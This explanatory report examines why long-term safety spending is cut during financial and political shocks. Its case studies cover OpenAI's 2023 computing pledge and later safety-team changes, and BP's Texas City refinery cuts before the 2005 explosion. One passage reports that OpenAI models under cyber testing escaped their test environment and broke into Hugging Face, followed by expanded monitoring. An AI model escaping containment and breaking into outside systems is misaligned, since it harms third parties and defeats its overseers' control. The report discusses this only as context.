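# Protecting long-horizon safety spending from financial and political shocks

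## What it takes for safety spending to survive a shock

Long-horizon safety spending pays for research, testing, maintenance or preparedness meant to prevent harm years later. Examples include an oil company replacing a corroding pipe before it leaks, a health ministry buying vaccine for an epidemic that may never come, and an AI developer studying how its next systems might misbehave. Organizations tend to cut this spending early when their income or political support drops. Governments, companies and charities have tried to protect it in many ways, from public promises to trusts that the spender cannot touch, and these protections differ greatly in which shocks they withstand.

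### Why safety money goes early

A manager cannot point to the accidents that prevention averted. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, asked why most companies get so little out of quality programmes and similar improvement efforts. They concluded that the efforts failed because of how they interacted with the economic, social and psychological structures around them, and seldom because of the techniques themselves. Safety work has the same difficulty, but more severely. A manager who cuts inspections books the saving this year, and if an accident follows, it may come long after that manager has moved on.

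Elections can discourage politicians from spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined American data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage.

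Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the usual interpretation of that result, that voters do not care about prevention. They surveyed a national, non-random sample of 2,932 American adults. Large majorities wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere, and preferred it to relief. People can say they support spending in a survey without having to pay for it, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. They suspect that voters seldom hear about prevention, since relief follows a newsworthy event and prevention does not, and that officials underestimate the support for it. Whether voters are uninformed or indifferent, an official who cuts the budget today loses few votes, but the remedies differ. Publicity could protect a preparedness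 budget if voters are merely uninformed, but if they are indifferent, only a rule that officials cannot easily change will protect it.

Few people inside the organization will defend safety spending. Pensioners know that a pension cut will hurt them, but nobody knows in advance that a test would save them, so the strongest defenders of a testing programme are usually the staff who run it.

An organization has to pay its lenders and landlord because they can sue or evict it, but nobody can sue it for choosing not to do research. Paying lenders first can harm workers. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rise with a company's debt and when its cash flow drops.

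### Revenue, asset and political shocks

A revenue shock is a sudden fall in an organization's income, which many companies experienced in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic. In a survey reported by the trade publication CFO, 77% of finance executives said they were halting all discretionary spending, and several planned no investment that year. Only 16% were cutting salaries. Half were also paying their suppliers more slowly. Companies can delay contractual payments in this way, but they still owe the money, whereas cancelling a test programme leaves no debt.

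An asset shock is a sudden fall in the value of the investments or shares that fund safety spending. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was an asset shock for any funder who pays for safety work out of those shares. Income from sales or taxes may stay steady during such a shock.

A political shock is a sudden loss of support from the government, board or owner that controls the money. A new minister might close a testing office because the previous government set it up, even in a year when tax receipts are rising. Safety work in a company can lose support in the same way when the board replaces the one executive who cared about it.

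Protection against one kind of shock can be useless against another. A foundation that spends from its own capital is protected from a hostile legislature but exposed to the stock market. Revenue from an industry fee continues during a budget dispute but falls when the industry shrinks. Shocks also arrive together. A recession lowers income and share prices at once, and often brings in a new government with other priorities.

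### The protective designs

The arrangements that people use to protect such money go by names that are easy to confuse.

- A pledge is a public promise to spend that nobody outside the organization can enforce.
- A ring-fence is a rule that money in a budget line may go only to its stated purpose, or that nobody may cut the line. These are very different protections under one name: a rule against diverting money does nothing to stop the line from shrinking.
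- A statutory mandate is a duty, imposed by law, to do or fund something. The law may impose the duty without supplying the money.
- An appropriation is a legislature's grant of money to an agency, usually for one year. The agency has to win it again every year.
- Dedicated revenue is a tax or fee whose proceeds the law reserves for one purpose.
- A government trust fund is an account in a government's own books that records money reserved for a purpose. Despite the name, the legislature can still redirect the money.
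- An external trust is money that an independent trustee holds, beyond the reach of the organization and its creditors.
- An endowment is invested capital whose returns pay for a purpose over many years. Its payout rule is the formula that fixes how much of it the owner spends each year.
- A maintenance-of-effort rule is a condition that new money flows only if existing funding stays at a set level.
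- Control rights are powers, set out in a company's charter or the terms of its shares, to appoint directors or block decisions. They set no money aside. They affect who decides about it.

The maintenance-of-effort rule is meant to prevent substitution, which is cutting general funding for a purpose because reserved money has arrived for it. Suppose a ministry gives a safety inspectorate 50 million a year, and a new levy on industry adds 30 million. If the ministry then cuts its grant to 20 million, the inspectorate still has 50 million, and the levy has in effect paid for something else. Releasing the levy only while the grant stays at 50 million removes the temptation to cut the grant.

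Foreign aid can have a similar effect without any explicit rule. In *Cutting Government Expenditures in LDCs*, a 1985 summary of their World Bank research, Hicks and Kubisch noted that governments seemed unwilling to cut donor-supported programmes because donors reduce their share in proportion. If a donor pays 60% of a programme, a cut of 100 saves the government only 40. They reported this as a common impression among officials and did not test it.

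### Who holds the money, and who can change the rule

How well these arrangements work in a crisis depends mostly on who holds the money, who can change the rule and how quickly, and what happens to the money if the organization fails.

A company's pledge offers little protection because the company holds the money, its executives can quickly drop the promise, and the money goes to creditors in a bankruptcy. With a government trust fund, the treasury holds the money and the legislature can redirect it only by passing a law, which is slower and happens in public. Bankruptcy is rarely a concern for a national government. An external trust offers the strongest protection because a trustee holds the money, the organization cannot change the terms alone, and the money stays in the trust if the organization collapses.

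How long a rule takes to repeal deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many shocks are short. A rule that takes two years to repeal will outlast a one-year slump even if a majority wants to repeal it. But a rule that is hard to change also keeps money going toward dangers that have passed or kinds of testing that newer methods have surpassed. This is a serious objection because AI safety research changes quickly. An external trust is limited too, because it protects only what the organization paid in before the trouble started.

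### The relative cut

One measure of how well a safety budget survived a shock is the relative cut, which is the percentage cut in safety spending divided by the percentage cut in the organization's whole budget. For example, if a hypothetical agency's total budget falls 10%, from 200 million to 180 million, and its safety research budget falls 25%, from 8 million to 6 million, the relative cut is 2.5. A value below 1 means the agency protected safety spending, and a value above 1 means it cut safety by a larger percentage than the whole budget.

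The ratio is undefined if a new government halves the safety line while the total budget holds steady, because the change in the total is zero. If the total falls by only 1%, the ratio can be large even when the safety line changes little. The choice of starting year also matters, since a line that doubled the year before a cut can lose a quarter and still be 50% above its original level. For these reasons, the percentage changes should appear beside the ratio.

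Hicks and Kubisch used almost the same index for whole sectors of government. They found 37 cases, in 32 countries, where government spending fell in real terms between 1972 and 1980, by an average of 13%. Spending on social sectors fell by only 5%, an index of 0.4, against 0.6 for defence and administration and more than 1 for infrastructure and production. This contradicted a common belief at the time that social programmes were the easiest to cut. Hicks and Kubisch thought politicians preferred to give up investment and growth because those losses were uncertain and far off, while cutting public services would lose jobs and votes at once. Safety budgets are vulnerable for much the same reason, because the losses from cutting them are also uncertain and far off.

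### What governments cut when money is short

Later research on richer countries first confirmed this pattern and then complicated it. *Fiscal austerity and the trade-off between public investment and social spending* (Breunig and Busemeyer, 2012) compares discretionary spending, which a government can set afresh in each budget, with entitlements, which the law obliges it to pay to everyone who qualifies. The study covers 21 OECD countries, most of them wealthy democracies, from 1979 to 2003. Its discretionary category is public investment, and its entitlements are pensions and unemployment benefits. It measures each category as a share of the budget, using a statistical method that allows for the fact that one share can grow only if another shrinks. Fiscal stress hit discretionary spending harder than entitlements, and the gap was wider in countries with proportional representation than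 in those with majoritarian elections.

Jacques's *Austerity and the path of least resistance* found a similar pattern in 17 OECD countries between 1980 and 2014. Governments under austerity tended to spare health care and pensions, which have broad support, and to cut infrastructure and research and development, whose benefits lie wholly in the future. Fardmanesh and Habibi's *What is Vulnerable During Fiscal Retrenchment?* (2000), which covered 70 countries in the 1980s, found that more democratic governments protected social spending better but infrastructure worse.

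Budget shares can mislead, though, because the share going to investment can fall when pensions grow, even if nobody has cut investment. A later study of sixteen advanced economies from 1978 to 2018 therefore measured spending as a percentage of GDP. It used a catalogue of austerity plans that economists had compiled from budget documents. The catalogue includes only plans that governments adopted to reduce deficits or help long-term growth, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a plan from the effect of a recession. The study excluded tax rises and estimated the effect of spending cuts separately for the year of the cut and each of the next seven years.

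Social spending was less protected from cuts than earlier work implied. Austerity worth 1% of GDP lowered it by 0.37% of GDP in the year of the cut and by up to 1.2% of GDP by the end of the period. The reduction grew partly because most austerity plans run for several years and include further cuts. Excluding those later cuts, a single cut of 1% of GDP lowered social spending by about 0.45% of GDP on average, and the reduction lasted. After financial crises, the total reduction reached 1.75% of GDP.

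The cuts differed in timing. Governments planned 83% of the cuts to investment for the first year, but scheduled about half of the cuts to social spending for later years. At first, investment lost more money than pensions and health care combined, although governments spend over three times as much on pensions and health. The social cuts caught up over the following years. The author attributes the delay to the legal entitlements that often underlie social spending, which governments eventually rewrite but need time to change. On this reading, legal protection delayed the cuts to those programmes by a few years.

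It also did not protect them equally. After seven years, health spending was down by 0.38% of GDP while pensions had barely changed, though both are popular. Research and development spending recovered after an early dip. That recovery is only partly good news for a research programme, because restoring the budget in year four does not bring back staff who left in year one.

None of these studies reports safety spending separately. Investment and research spending are the closest substitutes, but they are imperfect, because a new motorway has the support of contractors and local politicians and a testing programme often has neither. The evidence therefore probably understates how exposed safety spending is to cuts.

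### How far this applies to companies

Companies also prefer to cut what pays off later. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed financial executives at 401 American firms and interviewed 20 more. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up some economic value for smooth earnings, and 41% said they would turn down a hypothetical project worth more than it cost to meet stock analysts' forecast for the quarter.

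Executives were blunter in interviews. The finance chief of a research-intensive firm described a "disinvestment trigger". If earnings came in below the range the firm had announced, it postponed or dropped research projects that it expected to be profitable. Another executive admitted to deferring maintenance to meet a target, even when this meant replacing the equipment sooner. Only about one in ten of the executives approached filled in the survey, and what people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they did. But executives have little reason to exaggerate this kind of conduct, and some interviewees were describing decisions their firms had already made.

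In these examples, a shortfall of a few cents of profit per share was enough to stop research without any real crisis, so a company's safety budget can be at risk in years when a government's would be secure. Companies also move faster, because a chief executive can freeze hiring by email while a finance minister has to get a budget through a legislature. A privately held company has no quarterly forecast to meet, but it may depend on a few investors who can lose patience.

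The other large difference is that a company that cuts too deeply may fail before it can restore the money, as several governments later did with research. If it fails, its creditors will take whatever it had set aside in its own accounts. The government studies are therefore a fair guide to which lines an organization cuts first, but a poor guide to how quickly a company cuts them or whether it restores the money. Company cuts are also harder to measure, because governments publish their budgets line by line and companies rarely publish a figure for safety. Outsiders often have to judge a company's relative cut from its staff numbers, the computing power it gives its researchers, or its accident record.

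## OpenAI's computing pledge and its safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, is hard to judge even by these rough measures. In July 2023 it promised a large share of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems. Ten months later it closed the team leading that work, and it has since closed or reorganized other safety teams. Its revenue grew over these years, so a shortage of money does not explain the changes.

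AI researchers test ideas by training and running models on expensive specialised chips called GPUs, and no company has enough of them for all its researchers. A safety team with salaries and a public mandate can still get little done without computing power.

### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI made its computing pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a blog post of 5 July. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the new Superalignment team. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and the team aimed to solve that problem within four years for systems much smarter than people. No such system existed, so the benefit was years away. The team needed a great deal of computing power because it planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and then scale up its work.

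OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over "the next four years". It described the new team as its main research bet and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, 2023).

The post gave neither the total amount of computing power nor a yearly schedule. It also left open whether "secured" meant only chips already running or also contracts for future chips. Many members of the public read the sentence as promising a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI would own during those four years.

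Even the team was not told whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the computing power coming in the fourth year, according to one person familiar with its work whom Kahn (2024) interviewed for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*.

A made-up example shows how far these readings differ. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total supply then doubled annually, to 200, 400 and 800 units. Over four years the company would have 1,500 units to use.

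| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the whole supply as it grows | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

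The most generous row provides fifteen times as much computing as the least generous. The words "to date" rule out the most generous row because they tie the promise to what OpenAI had in 2023. A share of that fixed stock becomes a smaller part of the total as the supply grows. Even 20 units a year would be only 2.5% of the supply by the fourth year, and 5 units would be 0.6%.

The supply may grow faster than doubling each year. Senator Elizabeth Warren, in a *Letter to OpenAI*, put the company's later commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, including an agreement to buy at least 10 gigawatts of computing power from the chipmaker Nvidia. If the supply tripled each year, 20 units a year would be 2% of the four-year total.

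The pledge's schedule matters as much as its size. The four years end in July 2027, so a company that left most of the spending until the last year could still say in December 2026 that it intended to meet the pledge. Nobody could prove it wrong until the deadline, and by then a team that needed the chips in 2024 would no longer exist.

### What the team received

Kahn reported in Fortune that about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team all denied it ever got close to 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing stock. The team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between quarterly meetings could ask for extra capacity, known inside OpenAI as "flex" compute, but according to these sources senior managers routinely turned the team down. The team published one notable paper, in December 2023, on using a weaker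 AI model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing capacity held back its more ambitious ideas.

In practice, the team had to win its computing allocation again every three months. It could cite the public 20% figure in the allocation meetings, but had no power over the result.

Fortune's sources were anonymous because, they said, they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company if they spoke openly. Some may also have had grievances. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name, writing after he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The evidence that the team was short of chips is strong, but the size of the shortfall is much less clear because Fortune's sources gave no percentage for what the team received.

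Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him within days, after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos he helped compile that accused Altman of deception and manipulation. After Altman came back, Sutskever left the board and never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the trouble had affected the team from the start, before the dismissal.

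Both accounts may be true. A team already short of computing power could have received even less after its sponsor fell out with the chief executive. If so, the pledge failed in a political shock because support for the work had depended on one senior person, and nothing in the pledge replaced that support.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other. OpenAI then told the remaining staff of about 25 that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model". They favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theoretical work on how to make much more powerful ones safe. There is a reasonable scientific case for that preference, because researchers can experiment on a model that exists, but it also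 moved effort away from the long-horizon problem OpenAI had made the pledge to address.

More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI in April, told Fortune that about 16 of the company's roughly 30 staff working on the long-term dangers of advanced AI remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That is a fall of about 47%, but it is based on one critic's count and is not a budget cut. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up", and OpenAI could have hired replacements. He acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI told Fortune it was proud of its safety record.

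### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024 a group of US senators wrote to OpenAI about the pledge. In the letter, which is on Senator Schatz's website as *Letter to OpenAI*, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what percentage the research was getting.

OpenAI replied that it had committed at least 20% of the computing it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company and that it was still upholding it. Altman repeated the point on 1 August, in a post that NDTV reproduced, referring to "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither his post nor the company's answer on this point included a figure for computing already used.

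The original post partly supports OpenAI. In it, the company promised the computing to a problem that it expected many teams to help solve, and did not reserve the 20% for the Superalignment team alone. But that problem was the alignment of superintelligence. The post described the new team's work as an addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current products, misuse and bias. "Safety efforts across the entire company" would include that existing work.

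The difference could account for most of the pledge. Suppose a company had promised 20 units of computing for new research and was already using 15 to filter harmful requests to its chatbot. If the filtering counts, the company owes only 5 more. This has much the same effect as substitution, since the reserved computing goes to something the company would have done anyway. Because no definition was written in advance, OpenAI was free to choose the broader one a year later.

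### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

OpenAI created another team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. In early 2026 it closed the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the change to routine reorganization in a fast-moving company and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. The seven-person team accounted for at most a small part of safety spending, so closing it is weaker evidence of a cut than ending Superalignment.

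The Preparedness team was more central to the company's safety work. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and it designed ways to contain the danger. Aleksander Mądry set it up in 2023. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research job in 2024. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from its rival Anthropic to run the team.

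In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

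In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The newspaper linked the change to a "streamlining process" before OpenAI's expected initial public offering. Altman had been telling staff to drop what he called side quests and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company had already closed its video app, Sora. Nobody on the Preparedness team appeared to have lost their job, according to The Next Web's account of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

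OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget, which had first repeated the Financial Times account, apologized for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer headed the team (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The Next Web admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

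The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both say that separate leaders handle separate risks and that Scandinaro no longer holds the post he took in February. They disagree about whether those leaders still form one team. An outsider cannot settle that from an organization chart, and it matters less than whether as many people are doing the same work with the same computing power as before.

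The departures of safety staff from OpenAI that summer also have an innocent explanation, since they were part of a wider turnover. Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in the same period as the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites one person familiar with the company who called the executive exits a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders.

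| Team | Formed | What happened | Staff at the time | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Closed, May 2024 | About 25, reassigned | Safety work needs close testing of each new model |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Closed, early 2026 | 7, reassigned | Routine reorganization, with staff in similar roles |
| Preparedness | 2023 | Reportedly split up, July 2026 | No reported job losses | Not disbanded, with risk leaders reporting to the head of safety |

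The table covers most of what outsiders know with any confidence, but it does not include spending. OpenAI's statements about these changes do not reveal what any of the three teams spent, or how much computing their former members used afterwards, so outsiders cannot calculate a relative cut. The staff numbers are also misleading, because reassigning a team's 25 people cuts its headcount to zero regardless of how many of them continue doing safety research.

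### Embedding safety staff in other teams

OpenAI's defence of these changes is essentially that safety staff can do the same work from inside other teams. There is a good argument for this, since people on a central risk team can be far from the models, have little say over them, and write warnings that nobody reads. Someone who works beside the engineers sees a problem earlier and may get it fixed the same week. The Next Web noted that many security organizations have moved in this direction and considered it an improvement.

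Embedding also makes safety spending harder to defend. Once safety staff sit in eight teams, no budget line shows what the company spends on safety, and the company can cut it through eight small, unannounced decisions. Each manager also has a release date to meet. In a July memo quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a 2026 newsletter post, Chen acknowledged that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and release cycles "have come down greatly". Under that pressure, a researcher who is supposed to spend half the week on a problem five years away will probably spend much of that time on the next launch.

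OpenAI's history weakens this objection somewhat. The Superalignment team had a name, famous leaders and a public pledge of 20% of computing, and it still could not get chips. A separate team is easier to defend only if someone with authority over the resources is willing to defend it. But having a separate team did at least make the failure visible, because Fortune could ask what had happened to the 20% that the team had expected to receive.

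Events in August 2026 favour embedding, at least for urgent work. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Early tests then suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and expanded its monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered, and that OpenAI said it would not charge customers for it.

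So the reorganized company could still slow itself down at real expense, although OpenAI did not say who had made the decision. This kind of monitoring is also partly protected from cuts, because its cost rises with the training it covers. A manager cannot easily drop the monitoring while the training continues without breaking a rule the company has just announced, though the company could rewrite the rule.

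The 20% figure matches the 2023 pledge only by coincidence and does not show that OpenAI has met it. If the monitored work used a quarter of the company's computing power, the monitoring would add about 5% to the total. The monitoring also followed a break-in that made the danger plain to everyone, whereas Superalignment was preparing for systems that nobody had yet built. Embedding seems well suited to checking models that are about to ship, but it offers little protection to research that no launch depends on. OpenAI's planned share sale may make that worse. Executives told Graham and colleagues that listed companies drop research to meet earnings forecasts, and OpenAI would face such forecasts for the first time.

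Embedded staff would then have to argue for the work themselves, and a dispute in October 2026 may make them more reluctant to do so. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned in a public letter that their removal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The dispute was not about budgets, and OpenAI may have been right about the breach, but other staff may still hesitate to complain that their research has lost computing power.

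OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing how much computing it gives to alignment research each quarter, using a consistent definition. The pledge expires in July 2027, and without these figures nobody outside the company will be able to check any claim that OpenAI kept it.

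## Safety budgets run by the operating unit: BP Texas City and NASA

Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI's reorganized safety teams spend, but investigators saw the budgets of BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, after an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180 on 23 March 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), draws on more than 30,000 documents and 370 interviews and traces the refinery's spending back to 1992. The refinery's managers had to pay for maintenance, inspections and training while BP's executives told them to cut costs.

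### The cost targets

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with the American oil company Amoco in 1999. Under Amoco, the refinery's fixed costs, which include wages, training and routine maintenance, had already fallen 52% between 1992 and 1999, and its total maintenance spending had fallen 41%. BP's chief executive then set business units a target of cutting their cash costs to at least 25% below the 1998 level by 2001. The head of refining and marketing told his executives to treat this as a directive. One refinery's leader thought this unsafe after years of budget cuts and refused to carry it out in full. Texas City's managers came within two percentage points of the target in a single year.

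The Texas City refinery cut spending on turnarounds (planned shutdowns for repairs), fire drills, safety committee meetings, inspection staff and the central training organization. Capital spending to keep the plant safe and legal fell by $33 million, or 45%, while fixed costs fell by 23%. The percentage cut in this capital spending was therefore about 1.9 times the cut in fixed costs, though this is a rough comparison because fixed costs are only part of the refinery's budget.

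A budget line can have a relative cut below 1 and still be far too small for the job. Over the longer period from 1992 to 1999, maintenance spending fell by less than fixed costs did, a relative cut of 0.8, so by this measure managers were protecting it. Yet in 2002 a new site director found the refinery's equipment and infrastructure "in complete decline". Cutting a refinery's fixed costs doesn't reduce the number of pipes it has to maintain or stop them corroding.

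The director commissioned a study, which counted more than 80 leaks of oil and gas in two years and recommended another $235 million for maintenance. A follow-up analysis, also by BP, concluded that the refinery's problems were "clearly linked to the reduction in maintenance spending over the last decade". BP's London executives had the first study. In October 2002, soon after its release, the vice president for refining told refinery leaders that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and the manager of the part of the plant that later exploded stopped new training courses.

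In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst at BP's Texas City refinery and caused a $30 million fire. During a maintenance shutdown, workers had found that the pipe's wall was thinning, but the refinery restarted the unit without repairing the pipe. Three workers died in other accidents at the site that year.

Maintenance spending rose by 33% over 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. Putting off repairs had made them more expensive. When an industry benchmark showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, its leaders set a goal of cutting maintenance again, by 25%.

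In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% reduction, this time in the 2005 capital budget. The head of Texas City argued that this was too deep and won back less than half of it. The refinery had just made a profit of over $1 billion, the most in its history and more than any other BP refinery. The cut came from BP's decision to limit the capital it put into refining, which it considered volatile, rather than from a revenue shock. The 1999 merger was closer to a political shock, since a new owner took control of the money and had less patience with an old plant.

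Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees that winter found widespread fear of a catastrophe. They explained that managers closely monitored individual injuries, which counted for or against them immediately, but found it more acceptable to save on equipment because the consequences might come "later, on someone else's watch". On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

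### From the budget to the explosion

On the morning of the accident, operators restarted a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without draining any. The level gauge showed the liquid falling as the tower overfilled, a separate high-level alarm did not sound, and the sight glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. Liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, and its weight forced open the relief valves. It then ran into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a stack open to the air, and shot out of the top. The vapour probably ignited when a parked diesel truck backfired. The 15 people killed were all contractors in or near office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

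The blowdown drum has the clearest link to spending decisions. A properly sized flare system would have caught the liquid and burned off the vapour, and engineers had several times proposed replacing such drums. In 1993 Amoco turned down a $400 million project that would have removed all of them. In early 2002 contractors designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve the drum's unit as well. A smaller pipe would save $150,000, and the refinery manager told them to "bank the savings". Later that year another team considered connecting the drum to a flare, but budget cuts had delayed the updated relief valve study it needed. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost was the main reason none of these proposals went ahead.

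Reduced staffing is less clearly linked to the accident. As part of the 1999 cuts, BP merged two control-room jobs into one. By 2005 one operator ran three units, which took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift on a normal day. Start-ups added to that work, and the refinery's reviews had recommended a second operator for them. The operator on duty during the accident had worked 29 days in a row. A second, rested operator might have noticed that nothing was leaving the tower.

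BP also cut the training budget for its sites in the area from $2.8 million in 1998 to $1.4 million in 2004, and the training staff from 28 to eight. Operators had no simulator to practise handling a start-up that went wrong. The head of training wrote after the accident that managers had always objected to the cost, and that the company could have put several simulators in every unit for what the accident would cost it.

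The instrument failures are the hardest to connect to the budget. Technicians had calibrated the level gauge for a liquid of the wrong density because its data sheet was out of date. The high-level alarm had worn parts. Staff could mark a repair as finished in the computer system without doing it. Managers knew before the start-up that the gauge, the sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty. The Board blamed poor maintenance and testing but did not trace any of these failures to a particular cut. Some remedies, such as correcting the data sheet, would have cost very little, but the plant had lost inspectors, trainers and engineers, so its staff were less likely to notice the error.

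### How far the investigators blamed the money

The Board stated that budget cuts impaired safety at the refinery, and its list of root causes includes senior executives' failure to provide enough resources to prevent major accidents. The list also includes weak oversight by BP's directors, poor reporting of problems and a preoccupation with minor injuries. The Board did not claim that more funding would have prevented the explosion.

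A second inquiry, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), was more cautious. BP set up the panel at the Board's urging, with former US secretary of state James Baker as chair. The panel believed that BP had not always provided enough resources for safety, but it could not conclude whether the company had ever intentionally withheld them to save money. Its remit did not include finding the root causes of the explosion, so its caution does not contradict the Board's findings.

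BP rejected the Board's view. A spokesperson pointed out that the company's own accident investigation had not named funding decisions as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. This is a weak defence, because BP's own analysts had linked the refinery's poor condition to its spending cuts in 2002. A uniform percentage cut falls hardest on the plants that need the most repair, and Merritt (2007), who chaired the Board, told Congress that the 25% target was particularly imprudent given the age and condition of the plants BP had just acquired.

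### Why nothing inside BP stopped the cuts

Legal requirements did protect some of the spending, but managers treated everything else as optional. In 1999 Texas City's managers agreed to drop, for the "short term", all training that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, did not require. In 2003 and 2004 the budget for the unit that exploded still covered only initial job training and the refresher courses that OSHA demanded. The 2002 plan to deal with the blowdown drums also shrank to only what the refinery needed to meet a legal limit on benzene waste.

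Even legally required safety work depended on enforcement. OSHA's rules had for years required the relief-valve study that the engineers lacked in 2002, but the refinery never completed it. Between 1995 and the explosion, federal OSHA did not carry out a planned, comprehensive process-safety inspection at any oil refinery. It collected $77,860 in fines from Texas City in the 20 years before the accident and fined BP $21 million afterwards.

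BP's bonus scheme worked against safety spending. Half of the Texas City bonus depended on cost measures and a tenth on safety measures. In 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, most of which come from mishaps such as falls. The refinery's rate was a third of the industry average. An executive later said that BP's leaders had considered intervening at Texas City but held back because the injury rate was improving. The bonus also affected how promptly the refinery completed tasks arising from its safety reviews. It finished 95% of them on time in 2002, removed that measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and finished 79% on time in 2004.

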